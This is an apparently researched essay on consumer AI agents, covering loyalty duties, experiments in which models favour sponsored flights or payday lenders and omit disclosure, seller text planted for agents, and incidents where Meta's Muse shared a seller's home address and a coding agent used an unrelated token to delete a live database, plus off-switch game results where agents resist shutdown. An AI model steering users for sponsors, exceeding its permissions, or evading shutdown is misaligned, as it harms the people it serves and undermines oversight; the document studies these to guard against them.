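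Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* therefore applies the duty to the software and its operator together. The consumer organisation points out that an AI system can't fulfil a legal agent's obligations alone, so a trusted company or other body must take them on. Its proposal calls for guarantees at five levels:

- **Governance:** the operator's own rules make the consumer's interests its main obligation.
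- **Data:** the operator uses the person's data only for the person's benefit.
- **Instructions and tools:** the agent follows the person's stated preferences and avoids self-dealing.
- **Other agents:** the agent makes clear what it wants and what it has authority to agree to.
- **Identity and payments:** the system verifies who is acting and pays securely.

The third level would rule out the kettle commission. But the proposal is an outline, and it doesn't explain how to check that an agent has avoided self-dealing.

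Companies might object that nobody understands these models well enough to guarantee their loyalty. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, an opinion piece, replies that this would be an argument against releasing the agents, not against regulating them. That seems too strong, since it would also rule out an agent that nobody had paid to influence. A better reply is that much of the duty doesn't depend on understanding the model. A regulator can forbid a provider to accept commissions, or require it to report them, without knowing how the agent chose a product.

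### Four kinds of commercial influence

Commercial influence can be much harder to see than a sponsored kettle. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define it as a difference between two probabilities:

*P*(*x* | do(π), *u*, *c*) − *P*(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*).

Here *x* is a product, *u* is the user's preferences and *c* is the situation. The first term is the probability that the system recommends or selects *x* after someone has made an intervention π, such as paying to have an instruction added. The second is the probability with no intervention. The definition covers payments from advertisers, platforms favouring their own products, and outsiders who plant text without the platform's help. Qiu and Mei suggest disclosure as the remedy for the first, competition law for the second and security for the third.

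They sort the interventions into four tiers, according to what the intervention changes.

| Tier | What changes | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Product advertising | The product that the agent names | It recommends a sponsor's kettle | Look for the product's name |
| 2. Content framing | The facts or type of product that it emphasises | Asked about tiredness, it dwells on vitamins because supplement makers pay | Compare the answer with one produced without the payment |
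| 3. Behavioural redirection | The next step that it takes or suggests | It searches one booking site and never opens the others | Trace which step led to the purchase |
| 4. Preference shaping | What the person comes to want | Its stored notes keep favouring one brand for months | Follow people over a long period |

In May 2026, most of the advertising that companies had officially documented was in the first tier. OpenAI placed labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for users of its free and cheapest plans, and said the advertisements didn't influence the answers. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. These policies cover only payments to the provider, and even an assistant with no advertisements reads web pages that sellers have written.

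The third tier is especially important for agents because an early choice limits all the later ones. Suppose only one of two booking sites lists a certain hotel, and the agent picks that hotel in 30 per cent of its searches there. If a payment raises the share of searches that go to that site from 50 to 90 per cent, the hotel's share of bookings rises from 15 to 27 per cent, even if the agent treats every hotel on the site fairly.

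In the fourth tier, influence can persist without further payment. Qiu and Mei point out that a brand preference written into an agent's memory affects every later session. There is limited direct evidence that any company does this.

### Steering through the choice of question

An agent that asks about the person's aims can still serve a sponsor by choosing what to ask. Suppose the sponsor's headphones are more comfortable, a rival's have better sound, and both have the same battery life. The agent asks, "Which matters more, comfort or battery life?" Someone who cares mostly about sound might truthfully answer "comfort" and get the sponsor's pair.

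*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) used simulated shoppers to test whether an agent's choice of question can steer a purchase. One model asked the shopper a single question about two products. A separate recommender saw the products, the question and the answer, but wasn't told which product had a sponsor. Across 40 cases, the recommender picked the sponsored product 40 per cent of the time after a neutral question. The figure was the same when the questioner was told that the platform would benefit from a sale but that it should remain helpful. When the questioner was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the figure rose to 70 per cent. Compared with neutral questions, the targeted questions led to a worse choice in 12 cases and a better one in none.

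An automated judge then rated the recommendations in 20 of the targeted cases as consistent with the shopper's answer, but it also flagged that the questions hadn't covered the main trade-off. An auditor who checks only whether an agent's choice follows from what the person said could therefore miss the problem. The shoppers were simulated and the harmful instruction was explicit, so the experiment shows that this kind of steering is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

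### Would a model favour a sponsor?

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models acting as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged but didn't require each model to favour a few sponsoring airlines, which were chosen at random in each trial. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to recommend either a sponsored one or an unsponsored one that cost about half as much.

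Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64 per cent) than to those who seemed poor (49 per cent). Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the spread of scores is more informative than any one score.

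In another test, the user asked to book a flight they had already chosen from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway. When they did, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average and left out the price 21 per cent of the time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so a rule against lying would not have caught this behaviour.

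In the last test, the user was in financial trouble and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested these lenders, while every other model tested did so in at least 60 per cent of its replies.

View from the Wing's travel blog post *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the models were only following instructions. That is correct, and the study doesn't show that any company gives its assistant such instructions. But a duty of loyalty forbids an agent from following the operator's instructions at the customer's expense. The post adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, since a well-off traveller might gladly pay more for a better airline. This objection is weaker because the sponsors were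 random, so a preference for good airlines should have favoured sponsored and unsponsored flights equally.

A model's recommendations can also depend on whom it is told to serve. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many still recommended it sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often in over 90 per cent of trials. Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), which Li cites, varies whom a shopping agent acts for and reports in its subtitle that the assigned role induces sponsorship bias. An instruction to serve only the customer may therefore help, but a developer would need to test it on each model.

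### Asking for a table

A user can sometimes reduce a sponsor's influence without the provider's help. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, with 100 trials for each. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0 per cent. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, those rates fell to 1.0 per cent and zero.

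The table probably helped because the two flights had similar schedules, so listing them side by side made the price difference obvious. A table might help less with two insurance policies that differ in twenty clauses. Someone who has delegated the whole purchase also won't be there to ask for one. A developer could make the agent fill in a table using the person's criteria before it buys anything, but nobody has shown that this works as well when no human reads the result.

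The payday loans are a harder problem. The open-weight models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200, as measured by keyword counts. Maier and colleagues don't expect better-informed users or price-comparison sites to solve this, and see safety training as the only remaining remedy. A person in distress needs someone to tell them that the loan is a bad idea, and a table of lenders would at best help them find the cheapest one.

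Such measurements easily go wrong. The reproduction's first attempt gave a sponsored rate of 4.7 per cent because the judging model used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict. Anyone testing a purchasing agent can avoid some of these errors by counting what it bought.

### Can people tell?

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column gives the share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as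 zero.

| What the system did | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

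Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless it was instructed to persuade. With those instructions, it wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others. The tactics that correlated most closely with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. The chatbot chose its own tactics, so this doesn't establish cause, but it suggests that underselling the alternatives may matter more than praising the sponsored books.

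Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models they used, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Wu and colleagues found large differences between models when the instruction was only a suggestion. A model's good default behaviour may therefore protect users from a mild incentive but not from a provider that directly orders it to sell.

Participants could also give up their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. The persuaded readers seemed to value their books as much as anyone else did, which is some evidence that they weren't harmed. After participants learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion. But persuasion is less likely to harm someone choosing a novel than someone choosing insurance, because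 most people can enjoy many different books, while an unsuitable policy stays unsuitable however convincingly the agent described it.

### Text written for the agent

A seller can influence an agent directly through the pages and tools the agent reads. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which altered web content made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera. They also describe research in which shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" and favoured those the platform endorsed. If real agents behave this way, sellers have a reason to avoid the label and pay for something that looks like an endorsement.

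In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this text already contains advertising. In November, they examined 101,363 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools such as a hotel search. They found signs of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57 per cent. When they called the tools that were safe to call, 226 servers returned advertisements.

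Advertising through these tools is therefore rare, but only 9.3 per cent of the 6,499 advertisements carried an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destinations. The advertisements also changed when a query on the same subject showed an intention to buy. The operators of about half of the 226 servers had added the advertisements themselves, so a labelling rule that only advertising networks followed would miss many of them.

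Many of these advertisements may do little harm. Most of the ones the researchers could trace to an operator were affiliate links, which pay the operator if someone buys but don't necessarily change which results appear. But the researchers couldn't inspect servers that require a login, so the true amount of advertising is probably higher.

Marketplace rules do little about text aimed at agents. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the policies of 15 platforms. All required sellers to tell the truth about their own items, but none had a rule protecting an AI agent that reads a listing on someone's behalf.

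Sellers and platforms can also make each other's influence on an agent more harmful without coordinating. Affonso (2026) simulated a market in which platforms controlled the ranking of products, sellers controlled the descriptions, and both learned to exploit known biases in AI shopping agents. Together, their strategies did more than twice the harm to consumers that they would have done independently. The platform decided which products the agent noticed, and the seller's text then made the agent more likely to buy them. Although this result comes from a simulation, it is a reason to test agents against manipulated rankings and descriptions together.

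### The sponsor-removal test

Qiu and Mei's definition suggests a simple test for a conflict of interest. The tester gives the agent the same task many times with the sponsor's payment and many times without it, keeps everything else the same, and compares the agent's choices.

Suppose the agent picks kettle A in 62 of 100 runs with the sponsor and 40 of 100 without. The sponsor has raised A's share by 22 percentage points. If A costs $15 more than the kettle the agent would otherwise have bought, and is no better for this person, the average cost to them is

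0.22 × $15 = $3.30 per request.

With 100 runs of each kind, the margin of error on the 22 points is about 13.5 points either way, so the true cost could be from about $1.30 to $5.30. Detecting small effects takes far more runs, around 4,600 of each kind to reduce the margin to 2 points. A shift of 2 points costs the person only 30 cents a request, but it would cost customers $300,000 over a million requests, so a sponsor may find it well worth paying for.

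The tester has to remove the sponsor from every stage. In Li's experiment, the recommender was never told about the sponsor, so removing the sponsor's name from its instructions would have changed nothing. The tester needs to restart the task before the agent asks its first question or chooses a website. If the agent has a memory, the comparison should include one built up without the sponsor. If the provider trained the model to earn commissions, deleting a line from its instructions isn't enough, so the fair comparison is with a model that never had that training.

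A shift towards the sponsor can be good for the person. If the sponsor offers a real discount, the agent should pick the sponsor's kettle more often. For each choice, the tester should therefore record the product, its price and how well it meets the person's criteria.

To test the effect of text written by counterparties, the tester can replace each listing with a plain one that gives the same facts. To test the platform's influence, *CAVEAT* (2026) provides a shop that lists its favoured products first and gives them discount badges, low-stock notices and prominent reviews, none of them false. The agent can re-sort or filter the results, so a tester can see whether it looks beyond the products the shop promotes.

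Outsiders will find the test hard to run because usually only the provider can switch the sponsorship off. A regulator could require providers to run it and publish the results, or to give independent auditors the access they need to run it. Salvi and colleagues also suggest independent audits of the instructions that companies give their models.

### What disclosure fixes

Disclosure is the usual legal remedy for hidden advertising. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, US regulators require a clear and conspicuous notice, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires advertisements to be labelled as such and to show who is behind them and why the user is seeing them. A person who knows that their agent takes commissions can switch to another, check expensive purchases themselves, or decide they don't mind. Regulators also need this information to enforce any stricter rules.

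But labels did little to protect people in the book experiment. With the warning and labels, the share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label on the book but didn't realise they should also read the chatbot's arguments differently. The chatbot argued the same way with the labels as without them, and it sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

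When an agent does the shopping, the label on a tool's result is just text in the model's input, and the person sees it only if the model passes it on. Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a separate field to each advertisement, stating who paid, why it appeared and where its link leads. The person's app could then show this information regardless of what the model wrote, but its accuracy would still depend on thousands of tool operators filling in the field honestly.

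Sponsors can also influence an agent's framing, its questions or its choice of website, and then there is no particular sentence to label as sponsored. A notice that "this agent may favour its partners" would not help a person judge any one answer, because it would apply to all of them. It would be more useful to disclose the result of a sponsor-removal test, such as "Our partners' payments add an average of $3.30 to each purchase", so that people can see how much the conflict of interest costs them.

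Using separate agents for buying and selling would go further than disclosing that one agent does both. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a buyer's assistant shouldn't sell for merchants on commission, and that a brand should run its own, openly commercial sales agent. The household agent could then question the kettle maker's agent much as a shopper questions a salesperson. It would need to be good at resisting persuasion, because the sales agent would still try to persuade it.

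### Does advertising pay for access?

The best argument for advertising is that somebody has to pay for these systems and most users don't. Desai and Riedl cite a report that only 2 per cent of households pay for generative AI subscriptions. If providers couldn't earn money from advertisers, many people might have a much worse agent or none. Advertisements can also be useful, for example by telling someone about a product they would have wanted anyway.

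Wu and colleagues reply that an assistant with advertising may be much less useful than the same assistant without it, so comparing them only on price is misleading. They also found that some models steered poorer users more. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick interrupted bookings to mention a more expensive sponsored flight 53 per cent of the time for users who seemed poor, compared with 31 per cent for those who seemed well off. At a hidden cost of $3.30 a request, six purchases a month would cost someone $19.80, about as much as a $20 subscription.

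The argument about access supports some kinds of advertising much better than others. A labelled advertisement beside the agent's answer can raise money without changing what the agent buys. Selling influence over the purchase also raises money, but it leads the agent to make worse choices for the person. A provider could also charge every seller the same flat fee for each sale. It would then have no reason to prefer a more expensive kettle, though it would still earn more if the person bought a new kettle than if they kept their old one.

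## Proportionality of irreversible costs: the principle and the arithmetic

If the household agent buys an overpriced kettle, the person can usually send it back. Some mistakes are permanent, and even an agent that is loyal and never manipulates anyone could delete the only copy of a photograph or tell a stranger where the person lives. The proportionality requirement limits such losses without forbidding them, because many ordinary errands, such as sending a letter, can't be undone either.

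### A stranger at the door

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse, Meta's new agent, sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse arranged a pickup with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb wasn't there and didn't know that Muse had arranged a sale.

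It isn't clear how far Muse exceeded its permissions, but the loss to Robb is the same whoever was at fault. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, explains that Robb had entered his address as the pickup location. He had also chosen "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time" for replies to buyers, but expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer. Muse later told him that it had wrongly treated these two settings as permission to share the address, adding, "I never asked for consent." David Singleton of Meta said that in similar reports the company had found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly.

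Muse also accepted a low price, according to TechRadar's *You gotta never do that again*. Robb could still refuse to sell at that price, though that would annoy the buyer. But he couldn't take back the address, because deleting the message wouldn't remove it from the buyer's memory or from a screenshot. Robb also says that after he told Muse to stop sharing the address, Muse gave it to five friends he had asked to test the agent.

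### What makes a cost irreversible

For an agent, it makes sense to call a loss an irreversible cost when nobody can restore what was lost in time for it to matter, at a price worth paying. Taken literally, the term would cover every loss. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. He adds that reversibility is often a matter of price, since people can restore even a lost forest if they spend enough. Similarly, Robb could get an address that the buyer doesn't know by moving house.

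People easily confuse irreversible costs with large costs, risky actions and costs that someone can make good.

| What the agent does | What kind of cost it is | Can anyone restore the earlier position? |
|---|---|---|
| Moves $20,000 between the person's own accounts | Large | Yes, by moving it back |
| Books a tight connection on a fully flexible ticket | Risky | Yes, if the person changes the ticket before travelling |
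| Books a $400 flight with a $40 cancellation fee | Mostly compensable | All but the $40 |
| Permanently deletes an expired voucher | Irreversible but trivial | No, and nobody minds |
| Gives a stranger the person's home address | Irreversible and possibly serious | No |

The cancellation fee is a small irreversible cost. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) puts such bookings in a class between reversible and irreversible actions. To judge proportionality, the agent needs to know how much money is lost after the refund, which here is $40, not $400.

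A loss can be permanent without being important. Sunstein's example is a wisdom tooth, which doesn't grow back but hardly calls for special precautions. He draws a comparison with preliminary injunctions, which are orders that stop someone from acting before a trial. To grant one, courts require the harm to be serious as well as irreparable.

### Three questions borrowed from law

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test when a government restricts someone's rights. Adapted to an agent, it becomes three questions about any irreversible cost:

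1. Does the task need it?
2. Is there a way to do the task that someone could reverse, or that would lose less?
3. Is the cost out of proportion to what the person gains?

This applies the legal idea to agents and is not existing law. The fit is imperfect because a government usually restricts one person for the benefit of others, while with a personal agent the same person mostly bears the loss and gets the benefit. That person's own view of what the loss and the benefit are worth should therefore decide the third question. The test also leaves out costs to other people, such as the buyer, who waited 20 minutes with his wife and daughter when no one came to meet him.

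Muse's disclosure does badly on all three. A buyer collecting a keyboard has to meet the seller somewhere, but it doesn't have to be at the seller's home. If Robb did want buyers to come to his home, Muse could have agreed a price and a time, checked both with him, and sent the address last. This would have delayed the sale by a few hours at most. And selling one keyboard is a small gain to weigh against a stranger arriving at night.

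An agent can answer the first two questions without knowing how much the person values what might be lost, so these are the easier ones to build into software. For example, it can look for a refundable fare, or move an email to the trash instead of deleting it. It needs arithmetic only when every way of doing the task loses something permanently.

### An earlier attempt: penalties for side effects

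Before language models could use tools, researchers studied a version of this problem in reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Such an agent has no reason to avoid damage that the reward doesn't penalize. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give two examples. A robot crossing a room will break a vase that is on the shortest path, even though it could go around. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs. The designer wants to prevent the first kind of breakage and allow the second, without listing every fragile object.

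Their approach subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

reward − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′).

Here *s* is the actual state of the world, *s*′ is a baseline state, *d* measures how far apart they are, and *β* sets how much the difference matters. With a suitable *β*, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

Choosing a baseline is difficult. If the baseline is the world as the agent first found it, the agent loses reward for permanent changes that other people make, so it has a reason to prevent them. In one test environment, this gave the agent an incentive to take a dish off a sushi conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. A household agent with the same penalty might stop its user from deleting their own mail.

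Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Similarly, an agent rewarded for renewing a household's insurance could collect the reward and then cancel the policy. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step, and by projecting both cases forward to catch delayed damage.

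The measure of difference can go wrong too. A simple one asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Any irreversible action then earns the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, is the average loss of access across all possible states:

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

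*N* is the number of states, and *R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can reach state *x* from state *s*. In a toy world with ten states, all reachable at first, deleting one photograph might put one state permanently out of reach, for a penalty of 0.1. Deleting the whole album might put eight out of reach, for a penalty of 0.8.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in small grid worlds and don't claim a complete solution. Their measure counts every state equally, so ten wedding photographs differ from ten adverts only in the number of states each affects. Nobody could list the states of a real household, which would have to include what a stranger knows. The single number *β* also has to represent how much the task is worth to the person. In their review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) found the early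 results promising for some kinds of side effect but concluded that important challenges remained.

A language model already encodes, to some extent, that wedding photographs matter more than adverts, so part of this machinery is less necessary. The baseline problem remains, because an agent that tries to "leave things as they were" still has to choose which things to preserve and which point in time to use as the baseline.

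### The value of waiting

Suppose the only tickets for a school concert are non-refundable. A ticket costs $10 and is worth $20 to the person if they can go. There is a 60 per cent chance that they will be free, and they will find out on Friday. If the agent buys now, the person gains $10 with probability 0.6 and loses $10 otherwise, for an average of

0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $10 = $2.

That is better than not buying at all. But suppose the school will hold a ticket until Friday for $1. The agent can then wait and buy only if the person is free, for an average of

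0.6 × $10 − $1 = $5.

Waiting is worth $3 more than buying now, because it avoids an expected loss of $4 and costs $1.

This reasoning comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Sunstein retells their example, in which the authorities are deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging but can't yet assess the costs and benefits. Logging the forest now rules out preserving it later, while preserving it now leaves both choices open. An ordinary comparison of average benefits leaves out the value of keeping both choices open.

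Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, restates the model with two periods. In slightly different notation, the decision-maker should take the irreversible step at once only if

*V* > *δ* × *h* × *G*.

*V* is the first-period gain from acting now instead of waiting, *h* is the chance of news that would make the decision-maker want to reverse the step, *G* is how much they would then lose by being unable to, and *δ* is the discount factor for the future. For the ticket, *V* is the $1 holding fee saved, *h* is 0.4, *G* is $10, and no discount is needed over a few days. The $1 gain is less than the expected loss of $4 (0.4 × $10), so the agent should wait.

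If the ticket were refundable for a fee, the answer could change. With a $1 fee, buying now and returning the ticket if necessary would be worth $6 − 0.4 × $1 = $5.60, which is more than waiting is worth. Waiting is better only if the fee is above $2.50. The ticket price is the same either way, so the decision to wait depends on how much of that price the person could get back.

Waiting also gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains. If the person were never going to find out in time, the agent would spend $1 and face the same choice. With the numbers above, waiting is worth the $1 only if there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the news arrives by Friday.

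The value of keeping options open may be modest in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which this value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. The OECD found few other estimates. For a personal agent, estimating well how much the person wants to go to the concert may likewise matter more than carefully calculating when to buy.

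### When is it worth asking?

An agent often doesn't need to wait for the world to change, because the person already has the information. Asking is then a quick way to get it. Let *p* be the chance that the person wouldn't want the action, *q* the chance that they would catch the problem if asked, *L* the loss if it goes ahead unwanted, and *c* the cost of interrupting them. Without a question, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it falls to *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, but the person bears the cost *c*. The agent should therefore ask when

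*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the household agent is about to buy a non-refundable $400 flight, there is a 2 per cent chance that it has misunderstood, and an interruption takes up $1 worth of the person's attention.

| Chance of catching the mistake (*q*) | Value of asking | Value less the $1 interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.00 | $7.00 |
| 0.136 | $1.09 | $0.09 |
| 0.05 | $0.40 | −$0.60 |

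The middle row sets *q* at 13.6 per cent, the share of testers in Anthropic's study who blocked the dangerous command. People checking their own flights may well do better, but the table shows how much the value of asking depends on whether they catch the mistake. At these prices, asking is not worthwhile if *q* is below 12.5 per cent.

The cost of a question also includes its effect on later questions. If a needless question lowers *q* by one percentage point for each of the next ten such purchases, it costs another 0.01 × $8 × 10 = $0.80, nearly as much as the interruption.

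People can also refuse something they wanted. If *f* is the chance of a mistaken refusal and *B* is what the person then loses, the condition becomes

*pqL* − (1 − *p*)*fB* > *c*.

With *f* at 5 per cent and *B* at $50, mistaken refusals cost an average of $2.45 per question. That is small compared with what the question saves if the person catches every error, but if they catch only 13.6 per cent of errors, the question costs more than it saves.

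However, a low *q* doesn't make the purchase safe, because the expected loss is still $8 whether or not the agent asks. If a plain prompt is useless, the agent can ask a better question, which raises *q*, or choose an action that loses less when it goes wrong.

A refundable fare does the latter. If the person would notice every mistake in time to cancel, it saves the same $8 and is worth up to $8 extra. If they would notice only half, it is worth up to $4 extra. Someone who ignored the approval prompt might still notice a mistake when the flight appears in their calendar. At a 2 per cent risk, a refundable fare that costs $60 more is a bad buy. But if the person has said there is a 30 per cent chance that they won't travel, and they will know before the cancellation deadline, the same fare is worth up to $120 extra.

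### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known formal model of an agent that defers to a person. In the model, a robot is considering an action but is uncertain of the action's value to a human, *U*. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action exactly when *U* is positive.

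With the concert numbers, acting at once is worth 2. Deferring to a rational human is worth 6, because the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. In this setting, deferring never does worse than acting or switching off, and it does strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether *U* is positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Graham-Tomasi links the value of waiting to the same idea.

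Now suppose that the human gets the answer wrong with probability *e*, in either direction. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only while *e* is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model of error, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring is

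Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π* is the probability that the human allows an action of a given value, *π*′ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A robot gains more from deferring when it is uncertain, and loses more from being overruled at random when it is confident in its plan. If the human approves everything, then *π*′ and Pr(*C*) are both zero for a plan that looks good, so the robot gains nothing by deferring and any interruption is a waste.

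Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the limits of deference with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They also warn that, although an overconfident agent is hard to correct, an agent that doubts everything isn't much use.

Later versions of the game are less reassuring. *The Off-Switch Game* leaves out the possibility that the robot knows things the human doesn't, as a household agent would after reading four hundred fares. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds this possibility and finds that an agent aiming only for the best average result should sometimes avoid being switched off, even when the human it assists is perfectly rational. Limited communication between the two can make the agent defer less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's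 rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

These results concern what an agent has reason to do given its goal, and don't settle what the person is entitled to. The requirement of non-domination rules out taking the stop button away from a careless customer, though a provider could use the toddler example to justify it. The agent can use the arithmetic to decide when to interrupt the person, but the person should be able to stop it at any time.

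### Objections to the arithmetic

An action can have a positive expected value and still risk a loss that the person couldn't bear. Suppose the agent can move $40,000 of savings to an account that pays $100 a year more, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending the money irrecoverably to a fraudster. The expected loss is $40, so the move is worthwhile on average. Someone whose retirement depends on the money could sensibly refuse, because they have no other savings and couldn't make up the loss with gains from many similar moves. A designer could set a ceiling on the possible loss, above which the agent never acts without the person's explicit decision, whatever the expected value. The ceiling would need to apply only to losses above a minimum probability, since almost any action has some remote chance of disaster.

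Some losses don't have a natural price. Sunstein argues that people who call the loss of a species irreversible often mean that it is different in kind from money, and he says the same of friendships and children. He doesn't conclude that they are infinitely valuable, and he notes that people do put prices on the risk of losing them. The asking rule sometimes needs only a rough bound, and an agent can often judge whether a loss exceeds it without naming a figure. With *p* at 2 per cent and *c* at $1, asking before sharing an address is worthwhile if an unwanted disclosure would cost the person more than $50, assuming they would catch the mistake, or more than about $370 if they would catch only 13.6 per cent of such mistakes.

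The probabilities are guesses too. If the chance of a misunderstanding about the flight were 0.1 per cent instead of 2, asking would be worth at most 40 cents and the agent should book without asking. Worse, an agent is likely to underestimate *p* in exactly the cases where it has misunderstood. If Muse's explanation to Robb is accurate, it thought it had permission to share the address, so its own estimate of *p* would have been close to zero and under the rule it would have gone ahead. The designer could set a minimum *p* for certain actions, such as giving someone an address for the first time, regardless of how confident the agent is. The minimum would also be a guess, but the designer could base it on how often people have objected to such actions.

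The objection that changes the advice most is that doing nothing can also be irreversible. Sunstein observes that environmental regulators usually face irreversible losses whatever they choose, since money spent on preventing one harm is gone and may create another. The OECD makes the same point about global warming, where delaying action to do more research allows further damage. In the concert example, if the school wouldn't guarantee to hold the ticket and the person had a chance *m* of missing out, waiting would be worth $5 − $6*m*. If *m* were above 50 per cent, the agent should buy immediately.

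The penalties for side effects work poorly here because they compare each action with doing nothing, and so treat inaction as harmless. Suppose the home insurance runs out at midnight and the person hasn't answered two messages. A cautious agent that does nothing leaves the house uninsured, and nobody can buy cover for a fire that has already happened. The better choice is probably to renew with a policy the person can cancel next week, and to tell them straight away.

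## Classifying, checking and undoing an agent's actions

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file, which PocketOS had created to manage web domains. One command deleted the live volume and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

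In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the company that hosted the data, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that Railway's programming interface (API) carried out the deletion at once. The details of the test task and of the safety rules in the agent's instructions come from Crane.

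Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Both could be partly right, because Railway's narrower tokens limit which projects software can reach, whereas Crane wanted to limit which operations it can perform.

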